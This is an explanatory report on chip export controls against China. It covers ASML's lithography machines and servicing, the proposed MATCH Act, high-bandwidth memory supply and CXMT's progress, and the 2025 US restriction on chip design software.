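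TSMC used multiple patterning to make its first 7-nanometre chips without EUV in 2018. But Intel's 10-nanometre process, which relied heavily on the method, was delayed for years.

### Why only ASML sells EUV machines

Air and glass both absorb EUV light, so the machine has to work in a vacuum and use mirrors instead of lenses. It makes the light by firing a laser at about 50,000 droplets of molten tin a second, turning each one into a hot gas that glows at the right wavelength. Even the best mirrors reflect only about 70% of the light. After ten reflections about 3% is left, so the source must be extremely bright and the mirrors almost perfectly smooth.

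American government laboratories and chip companies did much of the early research on extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography in the 1990s. ASML joined their programme in 1999, while its Japanese rivals Nikon and Canon stayed outside. ASML spent the next two decades and billions of euros turning the research into a product, with money from Intel, TSMC and Samsung, which bought shares in the company in 2012. Chipmakers began using EUV in volume production only in 2019. A second supplier would have to spend a similar amount and recover it from a handful of customers who already have working machines.

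ASML also depends on suppliers that are nearly as hard to replace. Zeiss, a German company, makes the mirrors, and Trumpf, also German, makes the lasers that hit the tin. Cymer, a company in San Diego that ASML bought in 2013, develops the light source. The German and American governments therefore have some authority over EUV machines too. A Chinese competitor would have to match Zeiss, Trumpf and Cymer as well as ASML.

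### The controls on EUV and DUV

The Dutch government licensed one EUV sale to a Chinese customer in 2018. Reuters reported in January 2020 that the Trump administration had lobbied The Hague to block the sale, and that the licence had expired in mid-2019 without renewal. The sale has remained blocked since.

Controls on DUV came later and in stages. The United States restricted its own toolmakers in October 2022 and asked its allies to follow. Japan began requiring licences for 23 types of chipmaking equipment in July 2023. That September, the Netherlands began requiring them for ASML's newer immersion models, starting with the NXT:2000i. A month later the United States used the American content in two older models, the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i, to restrict their sale to advanced Chinese plants. The Dutch government took over the licensing of both in September 2024.

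ASML's current immersion scanners all have a numerical aperture of 1.35, so the older models can print lines as fine as the newer ones. The newer models place layers more accurately and work faster. The Dutch rules therefore make multiple patterning harder and more wasteful for Chinese plants but do not prevent it.

The three governments' rules still differ. The United States has stricter licensing rules for particular Chinese companies and plants, according to the market research firm TrendForce. The largest difference may be in servicing. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* explains that the American companies KLA, Lam Research and Applied Materials are barred from servicing tools in China's advanced plants, while ASML and Tokyo Electron still do so.

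### What Chinese plants make with immersion scanners

In 2023 TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes chips apart to study them, found a 7-nanometre processor made by SMIC, China's largest foundry, in a Huawei phone. In December 2025 it found a chip made with a newer SMIC process in another Huawei phone. The newer process packed transistors more densely, but still well short of the density of TSMC's and Samsung's 5-nanometre processes.

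These chips are expensive to make. The Financial Times reported in February 2024 that SMIC charged 40 to 50% more than TSMC for 7- and 5-nanometre production, and that its yield, the share of chips that work, was less than a third of TSMC's. A year later the newspaper reported that the yield for Huawei's Ascend 910C, an AI accelerator, had roughly doubled in a year to nearly 40%.

Low yields hurt AI chips more than phone chips because AI processors are larger. If defects fall at random on the wafer, then

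yield = e^(−*A* × *D*)

where *A* is the chip's area and *D* is the number of defects per unit of area. A 40% yield on a processor of 6.5 square centimetres, about the size of Huawei's, implies 0.14 defects per square centimetre. A phone processor of one square centimetre made on the same line would have a yield of about 87%. SMIC can therefore sell phone chips from a process that is still wasteful for accelerators.

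The number of scanners doesn't seem to limit China's chip output. A modern immersion scanner can expose about 250 wafers an hour, so one that runs 60% of the time handles about 108,000 exposures a month. At 34 critical exposures per wafer, a plant making 100,000 wafers a month would need about 32 scanners. Older machines are slower, and 5-nanometre-class chips need more exposures, but China has far more than 32 scanners. *Lithography War*, by the pseudonymous lithography engineer @lithos_graphein (2026), cites an estimate of 350 immersion scanners operating there, although many make ordinary chips.

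Most outside estimates of SMIC's 2025 capacity for 7-nanometre-class chips were in the tens of thousands of wafers a month. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that SMIC planned to double its 7-nanometre capacity in 2026. Whether that produces many more AI chips also depends on yield and memory supply.

### Stocks of machines and parts

China built up this fleet quickly as the controls tightened. Its share of ASML's machine sales rose from 14% in 2022 to 49% in early 2024. The US House committee on competition with China reported in October 2025 that Chinese companies had spent $38 billion with the five largest foreign toolmakers in 2024, 66% more than in 2022. ASML expects China to provide about 20% of its sales in 2026, according to *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive* (Zhang, 2026).

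Parts are harder to stockpile than machines, because a plant has to guess which ones will fail. But the Financial Times reported in December 2025 that Chinese plants were upgrading older ASML scanners with parts from the second-hand market. These upgrades could improve overlay, the main capability that Dutch licensing rules keep from the plants.

### China's own scanners

Chinese companies have been trying to build advanced scanners for nearly two decades. In September 2024 the industry ministry promoted a domestic DUV scanner, but its resolution of 65 nanometres and overlay of 8 nanometres are much too coarse for 7-nanometre chips.

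The first sign of a usable Chinese immersion machine came in September 2025, when the Financial Times reported that SMIC was testing one from Yuliangsheng, a Shanghai startup. Yuliangsheng designed it for 28-nanometre chips, and SMIC hoped to reach 7 nanometres through multiple patterning. SiCarrier, a toolmaker linked to Huawei, and AMIES, a spinoff of Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment, are working on DUV machines for 5-nanometre-class chips, according to DQIndia's *US lawmakers could eye 10-year ban on CHIPS Act Grants*.

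Before a scanner tested at one plant can replace ASML's, it has to run day and night for months with stable overlay, and the plant has to adjust its masks and photoresists to it. By some estimates, China will make machines equal to the restricted immersion scanners by 2030. @lithos_graphein thinks that is too early and points to Nikon, which makes immersion scanners as good as ASML's but still cannot get them into advanced plants.

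Chinese toolmakers probably have a better chance than the Nikon comparison suggests. Nikon failed to win over chipmakers that could buy from ASML. SMIC has to worry about losing access to ASML's machines altogether, and the Chinese government can press it to accept a worse machine. But Nikon's experience shows that a good scanner alone isn't enough to win customers.

China has also built an EUV prototype. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team in Shenzhen that included former ASML engineers had completed it early that year. The machine could produce EUV light but had not yet made a working chip, and the team was struggling to match Zeiss's optics. The government wanted working chips by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. ASML needed more than a decade to get from its first prototypes to volume production, so even 2030 would be fast.

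### Etching, deposition and inspection

American and Japanese firms lead in most other kinds of chipmaking tool:

| Tool | Main foreign suppliers | Chinese makers |
|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography | ASML | None selling |
| Immersion lithography | ASML, Nikon | Yuliangsheng, AMIES |
| Photoresist coating and developing | Tokyo Electron | Kingsemi |
| Etching | Lam Research, Tokyo Electron, Applied Materials | AMEC, Naura |
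| Deposition | Applied Materials, Lam Research, Tokyo Electron | Naura, Piotech |
| Inspection and measurement | KLA, Applied Materials, Hitachi High-Tech, Lasertec | Skyverse |

Etching and deposition tools matter more to SMIC than to TSMC, because multiple patterning replaces EUV exposures with extra rounds of both. They would be a strong lever if China had no alternative, but ChinaTalk reports that Chinese etching and deposition tools are already at or near the level that advanced chips require, even if they are slower and in short supply.

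Chinese toolmakers' share of the world market grew from almost nothing in 2019 to more than 10% in 2024, helped by over $40 billion in subsidies, according to the House Science Committee Democrats. Inspection is probably the best remaining lever among these tools, because KLA has more than half of that market and a plant would struggle to raise its yield without finding its defects.

Governments could also restrict the foreign parts that Chinese tools contain. A bill in the US House lists some of these parts as possible chokepoints, including deep ultraviolet light sources, optics, the electrostatic chucks that hold a wafer in place, and certain power generators. American and Japanese companies sell many of them, so the United States would need Japan's help to cut off the supply, as it would with finished tools.

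### The MATCH Act

The MATCH Act (Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware) would bring allied controls on chipmaking tools up to the American level and extend them to immersion scanners for any Chinese-owned plant. Members of Congress introduced it in the House on 2 April 2026 and in the Senate on 13 April.

Both versions first give allies time to adopt matching controls. If an ally doesn't, Washington must impose them itself. These controls cover any foreign machine with any American content, or with a chip presumably made using American technology. Almost every modern machine contains such a chip.

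The U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026) and the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026) differ most on servicing. The Senate text is stricter, and the House text would expire after five years.

| | House committee text | Senate bill as introduced |
|---|---|---|
| Time for allies to act | 240 days, plus up to 60 | 150 days, plus up to 90 |
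| Sales of immersion scanners | Licence, normally refused | Licence, with a policy of refusal |
| Servicing in covered plants | Licence, with no set policy | Licence, with a policy of refusal |

Both versions exempt existing foreign-owned plants in China, such as Samsung's. They differ on servicing, although ChinaTalk considers them identical in substance. Under the House text, an official could approve every application from ASML.

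The bill also defines chokepoints in its own way. A tool counts if no "country of concern", a group that includes China, makes a tool comparable to the market leader's in high volume. The Senate text counts a Chinese tool as comparable only if advanced chipmakers outside those countries would be equally willing to use it. A sanctioned buyer would apply a far lower standard, so SMIC might make do with Yuliangsheng's scanners for years before TSMC would consider one, and the ban would stay in force throughout.

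The original House bill alarmed the industry. Freifeld reported for Reuters in April that the bill's sponsor had removed many restrictions, including a countrywide ban on cryogenic etching tools, which Lam Research and Tokyo Electron make. The new version kept the countrywide restriction on immersion scanners and a ban on foreign firms' sales to certain plants of SMIC and the memory makers CXMT and YMTC. The House Foreign Affairs Committee (2026) approved it 36 to 8 on 22 April.

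By December the bill's best chance of passing was as part of the annual defence bill. Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, supported adding it on 3 December, according to a Politico article quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval the negotiators needed. They had also softened the servicing provision from a ban on ASML to a requirement for American permission, which is close to the House text.

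The MATCH Act had not become law by 8 December. IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) reports that Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, called the bill too broad and said it might slip to 2027. If it does not pass before the new Congress begins in January, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

The Dutch government opposes the MATCH Act because it wants to decide for itself what Dutch companies export, and its trade minister was due in Washington to argue against the bill. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) reports that up to $9 billion of ASML's sales are at risk.

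Allies have refused American export controls before. In 1982 the Reagan administration ordered American companies and their European subsidiaries to stop work on a Soviet gas pipeline. European governments told the companies to carry on, and Reagan withdrew the order within months. ChinaTalk doubts that the MATCH Act would cause as much anger, because the Netherlands and Japan have negotiated over these controls for years and the pipeline mattered more to Europe's security than tool sales do. But the United States needs ASML at least as much as ASML needs American parts. Cutting the company off would hurt TSMC, Intel and the American AI industry.

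### Should ASML stop servicing the scanners?

Scanners need constant maintenance because lasers wear out and parts drift out of alignment, so engineers from the toolmaker work full-time in the plants to fix them. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the bill, argues that tighter sales rules and an end to servicing could make Huawei's existing machines obsolete within a few years. ChinaTalk mentions some experts who think all such tools would stop working within a year. China already owns enough scanners to make a lot of advanced chips. A ban on new sales only limits growth, so ending service is the only way to reduce China's current capacity.

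A complete stop within a year seems unlikely. Most of the engineers who service the tools in China are Chinese, and Chinese plants could hire them if ASML left. Replacing parts would be harder. Only a few companies make lasers for immersion scanners, chiefly Cymer and Japan's Gigaphoton, but Beijing RSLaser makes some in China, and unauthorised suppliers copy other parts. Plants could also strip some scanners to keep others running, though this doesn't help with lasers, which wear out in every machine. If half of the working scanners failed each year, about 44 of the 350 would remain after three years. Making 100,000 wafers a month takes 32, so that would be enough if the remaining scanners were accurate enough.

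@lithos_graphein, an engineer, opposes ending service because a Chinese toolmaker could take over the work on a fleet the engineer values at over $25 billion. That company could study the scanners part by part and collect the data they produce, which ASML uses to improve its designs and which even the plants using the scanners cannot see. The engineer argues that continued servicing and limited sales keep Chinese plants loyal to ASML and deprive local rivals of customers, and that chips made on today's machines will become obsolete anyway.

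Parts of this argument are convincing. The Shenzhen prototype suggests that experienced engineers are at least as valuable to China as the machines, and ending service would release many of them at once. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, has said that the MATCH Act would speed up China's own development, although ASML has $9 billion at stake.

A Chinese plant can already take apart a scanner it owns, and China is funding replacements whether or not ASML stays. Ending service would therefore lower Chinese chip output for only a few years, and a Chinese scanner would arrive somewhat sooner. Whether that makes sense depends mostly on when advanced chips will matter most. Ending service looks attractive if the next three years are decisive for AI, but keeping ASML's engineers in the plants looks better if the competition lasts for decades.

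Servicing is also useful for monitoring, because the machines' data could show how heavily plants use them. If a servicing licence required ASML to report that data, inspectors could independently check how many wafers a plant was producing. The House text would allow such conditions, while a policy of refusing licences would rule out both the servicing and the reporting. A plant that objected could turn the engineers away, but it would then have to maintain the scanners itself.

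## How strong a lever is high-bandwidth memory?

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) probably limits China's output of AI chips more than any other input at the end of 2026. Since December 2024 the United States has normally refused to let the three main suppliers sell it to Chinese firms. China's largest memory maker is now starting to produce an advanced version even though most of its chips fail. HBM will probably be easier for China to replace than lithography machines, because a factory can make it without EUV.

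### Why AI chips wait for data

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of one. For each token, the processor multiplies numbers by the model's weights, the billions of values it learned in training. The weights don't fit on the processor, so it has to read them from memory every time. If the model uses all its weights for each token, its top speed for one user is

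tokens per second = memory bandwidth / size of the weights

A model with 100 billion one-byte weights takes up 100 gigabytes, and the processor must read all of it to write each token. A server with twelve modules of ordinary DDR5 memory reads about 600 gigabytes a second, so each read takes 0.17 seconds and the server writes at most six tokens a second. Nvidia's H200, which has HBM, reads 4,800 gigabytes a second, so each read takes 0.021 seconds and it can write 48 tokens a second. The multiplications for each token take the H200 only about 0.0001 seconds, so even with HBM the processor spends more than 99% of its time waiting for data.

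Cloud companies reduce the waste by serving many users with each reading of the weights. But the chip must also store and reread a separate record of each conversation, so memory limits the number of users too. Training processes thousands of tokens for each reading of the weights, so slow memory hurts it less. A shortage of HBM should therefore hurt inference more than training, although US officials consider it critical to both.

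### Stacks and wires

HBM is fast mainly because it has more wires. A DDR5 module sends data over 64 wires at about 6.4 billion bits a second each, or 51 gigabytes a second in total. A stack of HBM3E, the generation that currently earns most HBM revenue, has 1,024 wires, each running at 9.2 billion bits a second or more, according to the Hungarian hardware report *2026 végén indul a CXMT HBM3E tömeggyártása* (HardverFokusz.hu, 2026). That gives about 1,200 gigabytes a second. Each wire is less than one and a half times as fast as in DDR5, but there are 16 times as many. HBM4, the newest generation, doubles the number of wires.

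To make an HBM stack, the manufacturer etches thousands of holes through each memory chip and fills them with copper. It grinds the chips thinner than a sheet of paper, piles up eight or twelve of them and bonds them to a base chip that exchanges data with the processor. One bad layer can ruin the stack. If each layer bonds correctly 98% of the time, 85% of eight-layer stacks work and 78% of twelve-layer ones, even if every chip was good before bonding. HBM also uses a lot of manufacturing capacity. Micron has said that HBM3E needs about three times as much wafer area as DDR5 for the same amount of memory.

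### Advanced packaging

Eight stacks need more than 8,000 data wires to the processor, far too many for an ordinary circuit board. The wires run instead through an interposer, a densely wired base under the chips. In TSMC's CoWoS ("chip on wafer on substrate") process, the interposer starts as part of a silicon wafer. TSMC bonds the processors and stacks to this wafer, fills the gaps with resin, cuts the wafer into units and mounts each unit on a substrate that connects it to the board.

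Packaging became a separate constraint in 2023, when orders for Nvidia's chips jumped. That September, TSMC's chairman at the time, Mark Liu, said the company was short of CoWoS packaging capacity rather than chips and could meet only about 80% of its customers' needs. Part of the problem is the size of the finished units. One wafer of processors is enough for about 30 Blackwell GPUs, but analysts estimate that a packaging wafer holds about 16, so each processor wafer needs almost two packaging wafers. A failed bond is also expensive because it can waste two processors and eight memory stacks.

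TSMC has expanded its packaging capacity several times since then. Its lead is a weak lever against China, because Chinese companies already package Huawei's accelerators at home. Packaging firms are more useful to governments as a checkpoint, since they can see what a finished chip contains.

### Three suppliers in a shortage

SK Hynix still leads in HBM, but Samsung is catching up quickly, as Jie (2026), in *Samsung narrows HBM gap with SK hynix*, describes. Samsung has also retaken the lead in DRAM as a whole. The HBM shares below come from Counterpoint Research and the DRAM shares from TrendForce:

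| Company | HBM revenue, first quarter of 2026 | HBM revenue, second quarter | All DRAM revenue, third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| SK Hynix | 58% | 50% | 28.7% |
| Samsung | 21% | 33% | 37.8% |
| Micron | about 21% | 18% | 20.6% |

Samsung may already sell more HBM than SK Hynix. The investment bank Bernstein estimates that Samsung sold $8.7 billion of it in the third quarter and SK Hynix $7.6 billion, according to a Korean news report, *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석* (권, 2026). SK Hynix had trouble getting customers to approve its HBM4. These changes matter to Nvidia, which can bargain with more than one supplier, but hardly at all to export-control officials, because the market's HHI has fallen only slightly, to about 3,900, and South Korea's share has risen from 79% to 83%.

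All three companies are selling into a severe shortage. DRAM prices roughly quadrupled between autumn 2025 and August 2026 (Akhter, 2026, *The True Cost of Cheap Chips*). Worldwide DRAM revenue rose another 24.5% in the third quarter, to more than $192 billion (Evertiq, 2026, *DRAM revenue jumps 24.5% as cloud giants keep ordering*). SK Hynix had an operating margin of 80% that quarter and has signed long-term agreements with 14 major customers (Hsiao, 2026, *SK Hynix's record quarter shows AI demand turning memory into a contracted*).

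Long-term contracts largely determine who gets the memory. American cloud companies negotiated multi-year supply contracts and then ordered more. About half of all purchases have a price cap under such contracts, according to TrendForce figures reported in *3분기 D램 매출 24.5% 증가…삼성 1위 수성·SK 43% 성장* (박, 2026). PC and phone makers are struggling to absorb price increases. Apple, Dell and HP have considered buying from ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), China's largest DRAM maker.

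The shortage has also made ordinary memory so profitable that manufacturers no longer give HBM priority in their factories. Bernstein estimates that Samsung and SK Hynix got only about an eighth of their DRAM revenue from HBM in the third quarter. According to TrendForce, SK Hynix moved some production lines from HBM to ordinary memory while it waited for customers to approve its HBM4. Accelerator designers therefore have to outbid phone and server makers as well as other AI companies.

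### The December 2024 control

The United States first restricted HBM itself in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), which took effect on 2 December 2024. The rule covers any memory above a certain bandwidth density:

bandwidth in gigabytes per second / area in square millimetres > 2

An HBM3E stack of about 120 square millimetres scores about 10 on bandwidth density, and an ordinary DDR5 chip scores around 0.1. Every HBM stack in production at the time was above the threshold. BIS chose density rather than bandwidth alone so that chip designers could not avoid the rule by using more, smaller stacks.

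Exporters need a licence to send high-bandwidth memory to China or any other country under an American arms embargo, or to companies headquartered in one. BIS normally refuses licences for Chinese companies and approves them for foreign-owned ones. The foreign direct product rule extends the requirement to stacks made in South Korea.

An exception covers slower memory, with a density below 3.3 (roughly the HBM2 generation). American and allied companies may send it to packaging plants in China without a licence if the designer of the finished chip buys the memory directly and the seller ships it straight to the plant. If the plant is not American or allied, it must send the finished chips back to the seller, who counts the stacks inside. If the count differs from the number shipped by more than 1%, the seller must stop further shipments until it can explain the difference, and must report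 an unexplained difference to BIS within 60 days.

The HBM control does not cover memory that is already packaged with a processor. Officials classify such a package as a chip and judge it mainly by its processing power. BIS reasoned that the existing chip controls were sufficient, but those controls do not catch a package with plenty of memory and a weak processor. The research firm SemiAnalysis reported in April 2025 that intermediaries had exploited this gap by attaching Samsung memory to cheap processors with weak solder, so that buyers in China could remove the memory.

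### Changes since 2024

BIS controls on chipmaking tools apply to plants that make "advanced" DRAM, and the December rule set the threshold at 0.288 gigabits per square millimetre. Within weeks, in January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) lowered it to 0.20. That same month TechInsights measured CXMT's newest DRAM at 0.239, so the lower threshold covers it. The revised definition also covers any memory chip with more than 3,000 of the vertical connections used in stacking. CXMT's HBM3E reportedly has 3,000 per layer.

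The January rule also made packaging firms responsible for some of the checking. BIS had told foundries in 2023 to be suspicious of any order that combined HBM with more than 50 billion transistors. But a customer could order a smaller chip and hire another company to package it into something more powerful. Foundries must now presume that any logic chip made on a 16/14-nanometre or finer process is a controlled AI chip unless they can show otherwise, for example with a transistor count from an approved packaging firm. The first list of approved firms had 24 names, none of them Chinese.

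Later changes mostly concern memory inside finished chips. In April 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began requiring a licence for Nvidia's H20, a chip designed for China with modest processing power and fast memory. In January 2026 its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) relaxed the policy for more powerful chips. Officials now consider applications for China case by case if a chip's total memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes a second and its processing power is below a separate limit. A Chinese company may therefore be allowed to buy an H200 with six HBM stacks inside, but not the six stacks alone. That fits the control's original purpose of slowing China's efforts to make its own accelerators.

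The latest rule, from November 2026, requires licences for chips in data centers that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. It does not cover HBM, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule also keeps the worldwide scope of the foreign direct product rule for advanced computing and gives foundries and packaging firms fewer ways to clear a chip from a designer BIS has not vetted.

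### Washington's hold over the Korean companies

The control depends on South Korea. Samsung alone sells a third of the world's HBM, enough to supply China several times over if Seoul allowed it and Washington could not stop it. Washington can put pressure on Samsung and SK Hynix in two ways. Their Korean plants use American tools, and both companies have large plants in China. Since the end of 2025, they have needed yearly American approval to bring tools into those Chinese plants.

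During the shortage, the Korean companies lose little revenue by cooperating, because another buyer will take any stack that a Chinese company cannot have. The control may cost them more in a normal market, and memory prices have always gone through booms and busts. Reuters reported in August 2024 that China accounted for about 30% of Samsung's HBM revenue in the first half of that year, and Samsung would presumably want those customers back in a slump.

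### Counting stacks

HBM is easy to count as it leaves the factory. Samsung and SK Hynix ship from different provinces, so Bernstein could estimate each company's sales from public customs statistics. Korean officials could count much more accurately because they can see the companies' own records. They would also learn more about AI from these counts than from counts of EUV machines, because accelerators use most of the world's HBM.

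Tracking gets harder once the memory leaves Korea. In September 2026, 22% of Korean HBM exports went to Malaysia, which has a large packaging industry. Under the 2024 rule, those shipments need no licence unless the buyer is owned by a company from China or another embargoed country. Some memory reaches China illegally. Reuters' *China’s CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026) reports that Chinese chipmakers have been buying HBM through unofficial channels at several times the normal price. Such high prices suggest the smuggled supply is small compared with demand.

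### How much memory does China have?

Chinese companies had months of warning before the export control and used the time to stockpile HBM. SemiAnalysis estimated in 2025 that China had acquired about 13 million stacks, most of them from Samsung. Huawei's Ascend 910C uses eight stacks, so that would be enough for about 1.6 million chips. Huawei doesn't publish its inventory, and the estimate could be off by millions of stacks.

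Estimates of the output that memory allows also vary widely:

- Jeffrey Kessler, the US official in charge of export controls, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year.
- Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its 910C chips in 2026.
- SemiAnalysis forecast that CXMT would make about two million stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 of the 910C.

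These figures measure different things. Kessler was defending the controls to Congress and had a reason to give a low number. SemiAnalysis counted only what CXMT could supply. Huawei's plan would need 4.8 million stacks, so at least 2.8 million would have to come from the stockpile, smugglers or other Chinese producers.

News from late 2026 suggests that China has used up much of the stockpile. Huawei and three other Chinese designers have raised the prices of their AI chips by 20 to 50%, and Reuters reports that chipmakers cannot get enough advanced memory to increase output. *CXMT to start HBM3E production despite low yields amid tight domestic market* (Hess, 2026) also attributes CXMT's early start on HBM3E production to the shortage.

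### CXMT and Huawei

CXMT was making HBM3E in small quantities by August 2026, according to The Information's *China's CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips*. In October, sources told Reuters that CXMT would begin limited production within two months. Only 20 to 30% of its output works, compared with about 70% at SK Hynix. HardverFokusz.hu gives a yield of 30% for making the memory chips and 70% for stacking them, for a combined yield of 21%. Most of the losses therefore happen in ordinary chipmaking, before stacking.

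Yield makes a large difference to the number of accelerators. A wafer has room for roughly 500 HBM chips, or about 62 eight-layer stacks. Suppose CXMT used 10,000 wafers a month for HBM, a figure chosen only for illustration:

| Share of stacks that work | Working stacks a month | Accelerators a year, at eight stacks each |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 125,000 | about 190,000 |
| 30% | 190,000 | about 280,000 |
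| 70% | 440,000 | about 660,000 |

Huawei is also developing its own memory. In September 2025 it announced two types for its next accelerators, the faster of which would give a chip 4,000 gigabytes a second of bandwidth, close to the H200's 4,800. Huawei did not say who would manufacture the memory, and it faces the same limits on equipment as CXMT.

### Time to replace

Judging by product names, CXMT is less than three years behind SK Hynix, which began mass-producing HBM3E in March 2024. But in tests, CXMT's HBM3E performed more like HBM3, which SK Hynix has made since 2022. The Korean companies have now moved on to HBM4.

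Chinese designers can make up for slower memory by adding stacks, if they can get enough of them. Eight stacks at HBM3 speed would give an accelerator about 6,500 gigabytes a second of memory bandwidth, more than an H200 has. CXMT's main problem is quantity, which depends on yield and equipment.

CXMT can probably overcome its difficulties making HBM sooner than SMIC can replace ASML's scanners. Micron made its HBM3E without EUV, so the control on EUV scanners, the most effective lithography control, doesn't stop CXMT from doing the same. Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory* suggests that mass production could begin in 2027. China also has some strength in bonding and has drafted its own export rule on memory-bonding technology.

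The shortage is helping to pay for CXMT's progress. CXMT's share of world DRAM revenue rose from 8% in the first quarter of 2026, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Chip Industry Week In Review*, to 10%, or roughly $15 billion, in the second. American buyers could add to that revenue. Apple has asked the US government for assurances that it will not sanction CXMT, while a bipartisan group of lawmakers wants CXMT on the Entity List. Akhter, a Microsoft lawyer writing in a personal capacity, sides with the lawmakers, arguing that orders from Western companies would help CXMT become a global competitor.

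Blocking those orders would slow CXMT less than blocking its equipment imports, because Chinese customers will buy whatever memory it can make. If CXMT can keep importing tools, a yield of around 50% within two or three years seems plausible, and HBM would then stop being the main limit on Chinese accelerators around 2029. Without foreign tools, parts and servicing, that would probably take several years longer.

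## How strong are design software and interconnects as levers?

Design software and the links between AI chips are weaker levers than EUV machines or high-bandwidth memory, even though a few mostly American firms supply the software and links. The United States restricted sales of design software to China in May 2025 and withdrew the restriction within six weeks. In October 2022 it limited how fast AI chips sold to China could exchange data. Nvidia responded with a version of its best chip that had slower links, and the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a leading model on those chips.

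### From a description to a layout

Engineers start a chip by describing what it should do in a language that resembles computer code. EDA programs turn the description into a layout, which takes 12 to 24 months on an advanced process, according to Kundojjala, Patel and Wong (2026), in *EDA Market Primer*. The main steps are:

1. Simulation. Engineers run billions of tests on the description to find logical errors. Checks of this kind take up 60 to 70% of the design time.
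2. Synthesis. A program converts the description into logic gates, which it picks from a library of ready-made cells that the foundry can print.
3. Place and route. Another program positions the gates and runs billions of wires between them, with dozens of attempts over two or three months.
4. Sign-off. Engineers check that signals arrive on time at every likely combination of temperature, voltage and manufacturing variation.
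5. Physical verification. A last program compares the layout with the foundry's printing rules and with the intended circuit.

The result is a file that the foundry uses to make its masks.

Every step after simulation depends on data from the foundry. Each foundry supplies a process design kit, which describes how its transistors behave and which shapes its machines can print. At 3 nanometres, a kit contains more than 25,000 rules. Foundries write the kits with the EDA vendors, starting about two years before production, so a new vendor cannot support a process until the foundry gives it access. Foundries also decide which programs they accept for the final checks. TSMC, Samsung and Intel all want layouts that pass Siemens's Calibre.

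Customers rarely switch, because a change of program at one step means repeating all the later ones. A mistake that reaches the factory costs $50 million to $100 million and six to twelve months. As a result, one company leads at most steps:

| Step | Leading program | Share on advanced processes |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Synopsys VCS | 45–50% |
| Synthesis | Synopsys Design Compiler | 84–85% |
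| Timing sign-off | Synopsys PrimeTime | Over 90% |
| Physical verification | Siemens Calibre | Over 85% |

Cadence is a close second in simulation and dominates analog circuit design. Akimitsu's concentration index of 2,030 for the whole software market therefore understates the dependence. The index for timing sign-off alone is at least 8,100.

Newcomers have also struggled because the programs are so complex. Mentor Graphics, now part of Siemens, was the largest vendor in the late 1980s, when it tried to rewrite its whole suite from scratch. The new version arrived years late, slow and full of bugs, and Mentor never regained its lead. Since then the big three have mostly bought new tools rather than built them.

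### The 2022 control on gate-all-around tools

The first American export control aimed at a type of design software covers tools for the newest transistors, called gate-all-around, which chipmakers need at about 3 nanometres and below. In these transistors the gate, which switches the current on and off, surrounds the current's path on every side, and this reduces leakage. Members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of governments that coordinate export controls, agreed on the control in December 2021. BIS's *Implementation of Certain 2021 Wassenaar Arrangement Decisions on Four Section 1758 Technologies* (2022) applied it to the software starting in October 2022.

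The control covers programs "specially designed" to turn a description into a layout for these chips, or to optimise their power use or timing. But the same EDA program can often handle several kinds of transistor, depending on which foundry's design kit the engineer loads. BIS acknowledged that officials may struggle to tell whether a program meets the definition, and asked the public which features mattered.

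SMIC's most advanced chips still use the older, fin-shaped transistor, so for now the control mainly affects Chinese designers who want TSMC or Samsung to make their newest chips.

### The restriction of May 2025

On 23 May 2025 BIS sent letters to Cadence and Siemens requiring a licence to supply design software and related know-how to anyone in China, or to a Chinese military user anywhere. Synopsys received its letter on 29 May, after reporting its quarterly results, and suspended its financial forecasts the same day (Synopsys, 2025). Together the three companies hold more than 70% of the Chinese market, according to MLex's *US lifts China export curbs on Synopsys, Siemens, Cadence software* (2025).

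BIS used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that certain exports need a licence and takes effect without a public rule. These letters normally name particular buyers, and Kirkland & Ellis' *BIS Takes Aim at Chinese Semiconductor Industry With Novel Export Controls Approach* (2025) calls it novel to treat all of China as a risk of military use. Chinese customers could keep using software they had already installed, but the vendors could no longer send updates or patches or provide other services.

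BIS withdrew the letters on 2 July, effective immediately, according to Synopsys (2025) and Cadence. Siemens said the next day that it had restored full access and resumed sales (*A statement from Tony Hemmelgarn*, 2025). The withdrawal was part of a deal in which the US and China eased restrictions on critical technologies, according to Bloomberg Law's *Chip Design Software Makers Win US Reprieve in China Trade Deal* (2025). China's main leverage was rare earths.

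The forty-day restriction was too short to do much damage. Most EDA contracts now run for a fixed period, after which a customer that doesn't renew loses access. If contracts last three years and renewals are spread evenly, fewer than 4% would have expired during the restriction. A permanent ban would hurt much more, because about a third of the contracts would expire each year and the remaining copies of the software would fall behind the foundries' new processes.

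The cost to the vendors is harder to measure. Synopsys's revenue from China, excluding a company it had just bought, fell 22% in its 2025 financial year. Its managers said customers it could not serve were turning to local suppliers. But Cadence's sales in China beat its forecast that year, so the May letters cannot explain most of Synopsys's decline. The Wire China reported that the episode helped Chinese developers of design software.

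### Old licences, copied software and false names

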